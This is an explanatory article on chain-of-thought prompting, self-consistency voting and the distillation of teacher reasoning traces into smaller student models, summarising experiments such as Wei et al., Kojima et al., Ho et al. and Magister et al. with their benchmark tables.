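# Chain-of-thought prompting and the distillation of reasoning traces into smaller models, including Orca

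## Background: prompts, fine-tuning, teachers and students

Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique for getting a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. These steps are ordinary text, so anyone who can see them can save them as a reasoning trace and use it to train another model, usually a smaller one. Researchers call the strong model that wrote the traces the teacher and the smaller model the student. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. Microsoft's Orca, from 2023, is a well-known student trained this way.

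The main reason to distill a large model into a smaller one is cost. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, takes up around 350 gigabytes and needs at least five high-end graphics processors to run, according to *Survey on Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Chains of thought add to the cost by making every answer longer, and *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) gives that expense as the reason for moving chain-of-thought reasoning into a smaller model.

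### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is fixed and usually contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. Given a stretch of text, the model estimates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The software around the model then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-token answer takes 300 runs. Because the input for each new token includes everything the model has already written, reasoning written out before an answer can influence that answer.

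Training sets the probabilities. In the notation of *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), with the sign turned round so that lower is better, the quantity that training reduces for one text is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_m$ are the tokens of the text, $m$ is their number and $x_0$ marks the start. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. $P_\theta(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model, with those weights, gave to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. If that probability was 0.9, the token adds about 0.1 to the loss (with natural logarithms); if it was 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total loss across all the texts in the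 training set.

This first stage, which mostly uses text from the web, produces a base model that does little besides continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions, about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions look like that.

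### Prompting and fine-tuning

There are two ways to get more useful output from a base model. The first is to change the prompt, the text that the model receives and continues, without changing the weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, compared prompts with different numbers of worked examples. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, and a one-shot prompt has one example. A few-shot prompt typically had between 10 and 100, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in at once. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one it met in training. Either way, the examples affect only the response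 to that prompt, because the weights don't change.

A chain-of-thought example includes the reasoning between a question and its answer. Suppose the question is how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. An ordinary example would give the question and then "6". A chain-of-thought example also gives the working: four times two is eight dozen, eight dozen is 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. Yang and colleagues write the ordinary example as a pair $(x, y)$ and the chain-of-thought example as a triple $(x, r, y)$, where $x$ is the question, $r$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, originally using prompts made of such triples.

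Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights. Supervised fine-tuning continues an existing model's training on example inputs and outputs, such as questions with good answers. It uses the loss above, but as Lambert explains, developers usually leave the question's tokens out of the sum, so that the model is trained to produce answers and not to predict what users will ask. They also change the weights in steps one to two orders of magnitude smaller than in the first stage. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 that fine-tuning usually needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each task. The new behaviour then lasts without examples in the prompt. But fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or a company willing to run the training, while prompting requires only the ability to send the model text. Reasoning distillation generally uses prompting to get reasoning from the teacher,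 then fine-tuning to train the student on it.

A chat model's prompt is divided into user messages, assistant replies and an optional system message, which comes first. The system message holds standing instructions from whoever runs the service, such as today's date or a rule about tone, and the user normally neither writes nor sees it. Lambert's example is an instruction to answer in the style of a pirate. Software joins all the messages into one long run of tokens, with special marker tokens between them, and the model continues from the marker that opens the assistant's reply. The system message affects the reply because it is part of the text the model continues and because the fine-tuning data had the same layout. Changing it can change how a model answers the same question, and Orca's developers used this to obtain explanations.

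### Two ways to distil

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes distillation as a way to transfer what a large, slow network has learned to one small enough to serve many users. The work focused on classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of a set of classes, and relied on the idea that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. A network that correctly labels a photograph as a BMW still gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two reflects what the network has learned about how things resemble each other. A plain label leaves this information out, so Hinton and colleagues trained the small network to reproduce the large network's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. Because the informative probabilities are often close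 to zero, they first flattened the distribution by dividing the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A small network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In another version of the experiment, every 3 was removed from the student's training images. After a single parameter was corrected, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although its only training information about 3s was the small probability the soft targets gave them on images of other digits.

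The method carries over to language models directly, since predicting the next token is also a choice among classes, with the vocabulary as the list. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wrote it down for machine translation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = -\sum_{j}\sum_{k \in V} q(k \mid s, t_{<j})\,\log p(k \mid s, t_{<j})$$

At each position $j$ in the translation, $q$ is the teacher's probability for token $k$ and $p$ is the student's, both given the source sentence $s$ and the preceding tokens $t_{<j}$. The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary $V$. If the teacher put all its probability on one token, the inner sum would have only one term, and the formula would become the ordinary training loss.

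Kim and Rush then tried a simpler method. They ran the teacher over the training sentences, kept one high-scoring translation of each, and trained the student on those translations with the ordinary loss, as if a person had written them. This worked even though the kept translation accounted on average for only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability between German and English, and 2.3% between Thai and English. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality, and did clearly better than a model of the same kind trained without distillation. For English to German, training on the teacher's text even beat matching its probabilities word by word.

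Distilling reasoning traces is an example of this cruder method. The student learns to produce the teacher's chain of thought followed by the teacher's answer, and the loss treats both the same way.

### What a paid interface gives away

Matching probabilities requires the teacher's $q$ for every token in the vocabulary at every position. A laboratory that owns the teacher can compute these values, but most outsiders cannot, because the companies behind the strongest proprietary models keep the weights and sell access through an API, which takes a prompt and returns text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats probability matching as infeasible for teachers such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and names fine-tuning on their responses as the standard approach.

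Some interfaces do return a few probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens at each position. OpenAI's and Google's documentation also sets the limit at 20, according to *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026). Twenty values may cover much of the probability at many positions, so a student could conceivably be trained to match part of the teacher's distribution. But even these values can be missing for reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of thought without being asked for one. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Kajitsuka and colleagues also point out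 that models from different families cut text into different tokens, so the teacher's probabilities and the student's do not line up even when both are available.

When only the teacher's text is available, the default is still to fine-tune the student on it. *SODA* (2026) describes an adversarial alternative, in which a second network learns to tell the teacher's responses from the student's, and the student learns to produce responses that the second network mistakes for the teacher's.

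Training a student on text the teacher wrote has a known weakness. In training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's text, but in use it continues its own text, where one mistake can lead to others. Lambert calls this gap exposure bias. One remedy is to let the student write and use the teacher's probabilities to correct it token by token, which requires access to the teacher's internals. Probability matching has therefore come back mainly in laboratories that hold both models. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among recent models that used newer forms of it.

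### The tests

Most of the evidence on prompting and distillation consists of scores on a handful of question sets.

| Test | Contents |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8,500 grade-school maths word problems, about 1,000 of them reserved for testing |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects as people swap them, on which earlier models fell short of the average human rater |
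| AGIEval | Questions from exams for people, including the SAT, the LSAT and China's college entrance exam |
| MMLU | Four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level |
| AIME | A yearly 15-question contest for strong secondary-school mathematicians; each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard even for people with a web search |

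Blind guessing scores about 25% on MMLU and GPQA and close to nothing on GSM8K or AIME, so equal percentages on different tests do not mean equal skill. The tests also contain errors. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and estimated that fewer than 2% of its problems contain serious errors. One of the three sample problems they printed seems to be among them, since its solution counts 25 sodas drunk at a party where the question implies 22.

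### From written solutions to reasoning models

Researchers were training models on step-by-step solutions written by people before chain-of-thought prompting. AQuA-RAT, a 2017 collection, paired 100,000 maths problems with solutions in plain language, though Cobbe and colleagues found many of the problems formulaic and the solutions poorly checked. In 2021 they released their own dataset, GSM8K, with an early test of how much training on the steps helps. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when fine-tuned on the full solutions, compared with 5.2% when fine-tuned to give the final answer directly.

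Chain-of-thought prompting, introduced in 2022, got large enough models to write reasoning steps themselves after a few examples, so researchers no longer had to pay people to write them. From late 2022, several groups collected short traces from large models and fine-tuned small ones on them; Kajitsuka and colleagues cite six such papers, all dated 2023. The aim of distillation was changing in the same period. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* that earlier work mostly compressed a network, whereas work on large language models uses carefully designed prompts to draw out particular skills. In 2023, Orca applied this approach to explanations across a wide range of tasks.

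From 2025, the teachers were increasingly reasoning models, and the traces grew much longer. Lambert estimates that Alpaca, a 2023 set of 52,000 teacher-written answers, contains roughly 10 million tokens, and that OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set of over a million reasoning examples, contains roughly 10 billion. That is about 200 tokens per example in Alpaca and several thousand in OpenThoughts 3.

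## Getting a model to reason step by step

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* with an example about tennis balls. Roger has five balls and buys two cans of three, so how many does he have now? In a standard few-shot prompt, the example answer is just "The answer is 11." In the chain-of-thought version, that sentence comes after the working: Roger started with five balls, two cans of three make six, and 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought six more. After the standard prompt, the model answered 27. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

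The prompt works without an instruction to reason because, when the questions in a text are answered with step-by-step working, the most likely continuation is another answer with working. Ending every example with the same phrase lets a program find the final number and grade it.

Writing such a prompt takes little work. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand, did not tune the wording, and used the same eight for four of their five sets of maths word problems. Two other members of the team wrote their own reasoning for the same eight questions. With these versions, LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, solved 15.5% and 17.6% of the GSM8K test problems, against 14.3% with the original reasoning and 6.5% with none. On some tasks, it mattered more who wrote the examples. When the model had to track whether a coin was still heads up after several people might have flipped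 it, it scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's. In an early trial on reversing a list of five items, two authors failed to write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

### What the first experiments found

The experiments covered five model families: Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2, and OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex. Each model answered the same questions after examples with reasoning and after the same examples without it. These were the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, the maths set on which the models scored lowest without reasoning:

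| Model | Parameters (billions) | Standard examples | Chain-of-thought examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| UL2 | 20 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The best earlier score was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on thousands of solutions and paired with a second model that ranked its attempts. PaLM and Codex scored higher with eight examples in the prompt and no further training.

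The gain depended on how many steps a problem needed. On problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without reasoning. On MultiArith, whose problems need several operations, it went from 42.2% to 94.7%. Its accuracy at judging whether sentences about sports are plausible rose from 80.5% to 95.4%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it hardly improved, and GPT-3's score fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. One artificial task was to join the last letters of the words in a name. After seeing two-word examples, PaLM got almost every two-word name right, and 63% of four-word names, where standard prompting failed.

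Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting improves performance only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and most models under 10 billion parameters did worse with the technique than without it. The boundary in the table is less exact, since PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion parameters while LaMDA gained little at 68 billion. To find out what the extra size adds, the team read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The model had misunderstood the question in 20, left out a step in 18, and made other errors in seven. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM corrected a substantial share of each kind. For example, when asked how many six-inch pieces could be cut from a four-foot wire, the smaller model multiplied four by six and answered 24, while the larger one converted the wire to 48 inches, divided by six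 and answered 8.

### What the written steps contribute

A chain of thought might help for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. Wei and colleagues tested three such explanations by replacing the chain in the examples with something else. They compared the results with LaMDA's scores on GSM8K, which were 6.5% with standard examples and 14.3% with full chains.

The words around the equation in a chain also help the model reach the answer. With examples that gave just an equation before the answer, LaMDA scored 5.4%. In one problem, Mike scores four points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. Prompted with equations only, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which uses the minutes instead of the points and also gets the sum wrong. Prompted with full chains, it worked out five points for the second period and nine in total. Equations alone did help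 on simpler problems, such as those in MAWPS, many of which need only a step or two. There they raised the score from 43.2% to 50.1%, and full chains raised it to 57.9%.

Another possible explanation for the gain was extra computation, since a longer answer takes more runs of the model. To test this, the team replaced the chain with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. LaMDA scored 6.4%, within the margin of error of its score with no chain. Extra tokens without content therefore don't explain the gain, although the dots added less computation than a real chain would have, because an equation is usually shorter than a written explanation.

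The examples might also have worked by helping the model recall relevant knowledge from training. In that case, the reasoning should help just as much after the answer as before it. When the team moved it after the answer, the score was 6.1%. On the last-letter task, LaMDA solved 77.5% of cases with the reasoning before the answer and none with the reasoning after it. The answer has to come after the steps to benefit from them, but this does not show that the steps describe the computation inside the model.

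The reasoning in the examples doesn't need to be correct. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced the numbers in the example chains with random ones, so that one chain stated that 7 + 6 = 5. LaMDA's score on GSM8K fell only from 17.1% to 14.9%. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, cites several studies finding that models can reach correct answers from examples with invalid reasoning, provided that the examples are relevant and coherently structured. The examples seem to work mainly by showing the model what form its answer should take.

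Wei and colleagues also read 100 of LaMDA's chains for GSM8K problems, 50 that ended in the right answer and 50 in a wrong one. Nearly all of the first 50 were logically and mathematically sound. According to the main text, two reached the right answer by luck, but according to the appendix, only one did. In that problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model worked out 12 for each group and then gave 12 as the number left, without subtracting. In the acknowledgements, Wei and colleagues thank a reader for finding a mistake in the original version of this analysis, which may explain the mismatch.

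Of the 50 wrong answers, 46% came from chains that were almost right: 8% had only an arithmetic slip, 16% had a wrong number in an equation, and 22% lacked one step. The other 54% had serious errors, mostly from misreading the question. A calculator that redid the sums in each chain raised LaMDA's score only from 14.3% to 17.8%. Wei and colleagues warned that how reliably a correct answer indicates sound reasoning depends on the kind of question. A model is unlikely to stumble on the right number in a word problem, but it can easily pick the right option out of two or five after faulty reasoning. Anyone who collects chains as training text and checks only the final answers therefore risks including faulty reasoning.

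### One sentence instead of eight examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. They put the question first, began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. Because no example had set a format for the final answer, they then sent a second prompt containing the question, the model's reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed with a number.

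Most of the tests used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

| Prompt | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight standard examples | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight chain-of-thought examples | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The sentence "Let's think step by step" did much better than eight ordinary examples and somewhat worse than eight worked ones. But it needs no preparation for a new task, whereas worked examples have to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues put worked examples from CommonsenseQA in front of the MultiArith problems, the model scored only 27.0%.

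The exact wording made a large difference. Of 16 openings tested on MultiArith, "Let's think step by step" scored highest. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as no opening. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%. All the openings that encouraged reasoning helped, while the misleading and irrelevant ones did not.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt brought no gain on commonsense questions, and the score on CommonsenseQA fell slightly. On MultiArith, the model sometimes reached the right answer, kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one. Small models hardly benefited, just as they had hardly benefited from worked examples. The size of the gain could also depend on how the researchers worded the prompt that asked for an answer without reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, the model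 scored 54.8% with the added sentence. Without it, the model scored 12.7% with one closing phrase and 54.3% with another, so the gain was either 42.1 or 0.5 percentage points.

### Voting over several chains

Both methods have the model write a single chain, usually by picking the most probable token at every position. One early mistake can then spoil the answer. Wang and colleagues instead had the model write many chains for the same question, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and took the most common final answer. They called this self-consistency:

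$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $m$ is the number of chains and $a_i$ is the final answer of chain $i$. The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if $a_i = a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $a$ using only the chains' final answers, not their reasoning, and $\hat{a}$ is the answer with the most votes. In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM's single most probable chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of the random chains calculated 60 − 20 − 15 and 45 − 20, and both got the right answer, 25.

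Voting over 40 chains per question raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% and a Codex model's from 60.1% to 78.0%. The much smaller UL2 improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. When the prompt used "Let's think step by step" instead of examples, voting raised PaLM's score from 43.0% to 69.2%. On e-SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with standard examples, 81.0% with a single chain, and 88.4% with voting.

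Voting can work even when most chains are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. Out of 40 chains, about 12 will agree on the correct answer, and if the other 28 are spread over many different answers, no wrong answer is likely to get as many votes. But if half the chains misread the question in the same way, the vote will favour their answer, and adding more chains will make that outcome more certain.

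Wang and colleagues compared voting with other ways of using extra computation. On LaMDA, shuffling the order of the examples 40 times and voting over the results raised the GSM8K score from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 randomly sampled chains raised it to 27.7%. Weighting each vote by the probability of its chain made almost no difference, because right and wrong chains had similar probabilities. Answers with larger majorities were right more often, so a narrow vote can serve as a warning. The method needs answers that a program can compare, and 40 chains take about 40 times as much computation as one, although Wang and colleagues found that five or ten bring most of the gain. They also proposed using the voted answers as training data, so that a fine-tuned model could do as well with a single chain.

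### Where written steps help

The early experiments concentrated on maths, where the gains were largest, and many people came to assume that step-by-step reasoning helps with almost any hard question. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *To CoT or Not to CoT*, partly by reviewing 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct-answer prompts, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from chain-of-thought prompts was 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 points on maths and 6.9 points on logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without one.

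They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and little or nothing on questions about everyday knowledge or reading comprehension. On MMLU, which covers a mix of subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. One exception was StrategyQA, where 10 of the 14 models improved significantly, probably because its questions were designed to need several steps.

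To find out why chain of thought helps so much with calculation, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Models first turned each problem into a formal plan, either a short Python program for maths or a set of logical statements for logic puzzles. The model then answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step, and in a third version ordinary software ran the plan. On many of the datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain. Working through it step by step brought much more, and the software did better still in most cases. Written steps mainly help a model keep track of intermediate results, which a program does more reliably where one is available. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such programs.

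Most of their datasets had multiple-choice or short answers, so the findings are less informative about long pieces of writing or planning over many actions. The findings also concern prompting, in models that predate the routine use of long chains in training. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of more recent work, still reports that direct answers often do about as well and that longer chains are not necessarily better.

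### Whether the prompt still helps

The scores from 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. PaLM needed 540 billion parameters and eight worked examples to solve 56.9% of GSM8K. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter maths model from the French company Mistral, solves 83.8% when given only the question. Many models now write out their working without being asked, because developers train them on large numbers of step-by-step solutions. Pushkin and colleagues tested two other small models in the same way. The column for worked examples gives the best result from any of their prompts that used examples from GSM8K.

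| Model | Question only (%) | Worked examples (%) | "Let's think step by step" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 74.2 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 87.6 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 80.3 | 81.4 |

Worked examples clearly lowered Mathstral's scores. Pushkin and colleagues think this is because examples also push the model to copy their style and format, which distracts it from the problem. Examples that Mathstral had written itself did almost no harm, which supports this explanation. Some of the apparent harm came from how answers were marked. With one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in GSM8K's own format and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked the model for its final number.

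An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 14 points from the instruction, whereas PaLM gained nothing at that size in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the necessary size keeps falling as researchers learn more and fine-tune models to reason in steps. Size now matters much less than whether a model was trained on step-by-step solutions.

Telling a reasoning model to "Think step by step" adds little. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 GPQA questions, 25 times for each prompt, and compared that instruction with one to give only the answer. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, improved by 2.9% and 3.1% with the step-by-step instruction, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did 3.3% worse. Responses took 20% to 80% longer. For these models, the comparison measures only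 the effect of the instruction, because a reasoning model writes a chain of thought under either prompt.

The average scores of the study's five other models, which had no built-in reasoning, rose by 4.4% to 13.5%, though the smallest gain was not statistically significant. Their answers also became less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 17.2% fewer questions correctly on all 25 attempts, because reasoning sometimes caused it to make errors on questions that it otherwise always answered correctly.

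Even these gains depend on what the models did when Meincke and colleagues told them to answer directly. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that models often reason anyway. The team asked 29 open-weight models for the final answer without any working. On GSM8K, 43% of the replies ran past 16 tokens, and about two-thirds of those long replies contained a step of reasoning. The team then forced direct answers by writing the start of each reply for the model and cutting the reply off after 16 tokens. On competition maths, chain-of-thought prompting improved the score of Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial model, run with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over the requested direct answers and 16.0 points over the forced ones.

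The choice of comparison also affected which models seemed to benefit most, reversing the order of about one pair in five. It could even change whether examples with answers but no working seemed to help or hurt. On GSM8K, five such examples lowered scores by 5.7 points when the models could write freely, but raised them by 2.9 points when the team forced short answers. The examples had nearly stopped the models from reasoning on their own, cutting the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%.

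Ariel and colleagues examined 20 earlier comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop models from reasoning when they were meant to answer directly, so many published gains from step-by-step reasoning may be too small. Sprague and colleagues at least checked that their direct prompts produced the answer early in the reply. Forcing a direct answer by starting the model's reply and cutting it short can also change the answer in other ways. Ariel and colleagues recommend that a team measure the gain under the prompt it will use. Evaluators have fewer options with the current flagship models of three leading developers, which no longer accept requests with reasoning turned off.

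## Turning a teacher's reasoning into training data

The groups that began distilling chains of thought in late 2022 used much the same procedure but differed on details, such as whether to show the teacher the answer, how to lay out the reasoning for the student and how many traces to collect for each question.

### The basic procedure

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, tested the procedure on 12 sets of questions. It has four steps:

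1. Choose questions with known answers, such as the training part of GSM8K.
2. Prompt the teacher to reason through each question and give a final answer.
3. Compare each final answer with the known one and discard the traces that end in a wrong answer.
4. Turn each remaining trace into a training example, with the question as the input and the reasoning followed by the answer as the output, and fine-tune the student on these examples.

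In symbols, the filtered dataset is

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, \hat r_{ij}, y_i) \;:\; \hat y_{ij} = y_i,\; 1 \le i \le N,\; 1 \le j \le K\}$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ questions, $y_i$ is its known answer and $K$ is the number of times the teacher attempts each question. On attempt $j$, the teacher writes the reasoning $\hat r_{ij}$ and the final answer $\hat y_{ij}$. The dataset keeps only attempts where $\hat y_{ij} = y_i$, so its size depends on the teacher's accuracy. A teacher that solves 42% of GSM8K's 7,473 training questions, with one attempt at each, yields a little over 3,000 traces.

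One GSM8K problem is to find the total number of bolts in a robe that needs two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. Ho and colleagues would send the teacher this question followed by "Let's think step by step", the prompt from Kojima and colleagues. Suppose the teacher writes that half of two is one and that two plus one is three. A second prompt then elicits the final answer, 3, and a program keeps the trace because this matches the answer in the dataset. If the teacher had read "half that much" as half a bolt and answered 2.5, the program would have discarded the trace. The training example consists of the question, a short marker, the reasoning, another marker and the answer. After fine-tuning, the student receives only the question and reasons without an instruction, because every output in its training data began with reasoning.

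Some developers let the teacher try again after a wrong answer. In *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2022) prompted their teacher for a new trace up to three times.

### How much the traces help a small student

Ho and colleagues used text-davinci-002, which has 175 billion parameters, as the main teacher and smaller GPT-3 models as students. These are the percentages of correct answers for the largest student, which had 6.7 billion parameters, and for the teacher:

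| Test | Student, prompted to think step by step | Student, fine-tuned on answers only | Student, fine-tuned on one trace per question | Student, fine-tuned on several traces per question | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 5.0 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 78.9 |
| SVAMP | 1.3 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 30.3 | 64.7 |
| GSM8K | 2.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 | not tested | 40.3 |
| Date Understanding | 15.3 | 14.4 | 60.4 | 83.8 | 73.9 |
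| Coin flips | 46.7 | 72.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 76.2 | 56.8 | not tested | 61.8 |
| StrategyQA | 51.1 | 65.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 53.6 |

The team randomly sampled different traces for the same question, as in self-consistency voting. They collected 64 per question for MultiArith and SVAMP, both sets of arithmetic word problems, and eight per question for the other tests.

Of the 180 test questions in MultiArith, the prompted student solved nine, the student trained on one trace per question solved 60, and the student trained on 64 traces per question solved 96. The extra traces could have helped by showing the student several ways to solve a problem or by giving it more text to train on, and this experiment does not separate the two effects. On dates and coin flips, the student scored higher than its teacher. One likely reason is that the filter had removed the teacher's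 wrong answers from the training data.

The student still did poorly on GSM8K. In a sample of its errors on arithmetic problems, Ho and colleagues found that it often reasoned correctly but miscalculated. For example, when asked how many walnut trees a park would have if it started with 33 and gained 44, the student answered 83 instead of 77.

On CommonsenseQA, training on answers alone worked much better than training on traces. This may be partly because the filter discarded roughly four in ten questions, which the teacher got wrong, while the student trained only on answers had all 9,741 training questions. Some of the test's official answers are also debatable. One question is why Billy sets aside time for fun after work. The student reasoned that fun would help Billy relax and feel happier and chose "happiness", but the official answer is "stress relief". Thousands of official answers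 probably teach a student to choose between such plausible options better than the teacher's reasoning does.

Part of the gain on other tests came from repeated patterns in the questions. Many MultiArith questions share a template and differ only in names and numbers, so a random split puts the same templates in the training and test sets. When Ho and colleagues put all the questions from each template in the same set, the student's score fell from 34.4% to 21.4% on MultiArith and from 60.4% to 49.1% on Date Understanding. Both scores were still far above the prompted student's.

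Collecting traces was cheap for Ho and colleagues, who spent $1,981 on all their experiments, most of it on the teacher. They chose the one-sentence prompt because eight worked examples would have cost about eight times as much per trace, and they thought the money might be better spent on more traces. They also tried four versions of GPT-3 as the teacher, and the versions that were better at solving the questions had better students.

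### Showing the teacher the answer

The filter drops the questions that the teacher fails, which are often the hardest. To keep more of them, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, gave the teacher the correct answer before it reasoned. They rewrote the worked examples from Wei and colleagues to put the answer between the question and the reasoning. With this prompt, the largest PaLM reached the right answer on 79.37% of GSM8K questions, compared with 59.98% without it.

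Magister and colleagues compared some of the traces PaLM wrote with and without being given the answer, and found that most of the improvement came from PaLM correcting a single missing or wrong step. A model given the answer could instead have repeated the faulty reasoning and copied the answer onto the end. The researchers still discarded traces that ended in a wrong answer, which left 5,337 of the 6,725 training questions. About 4,000 would have remained if PaLM had not been given the answer.

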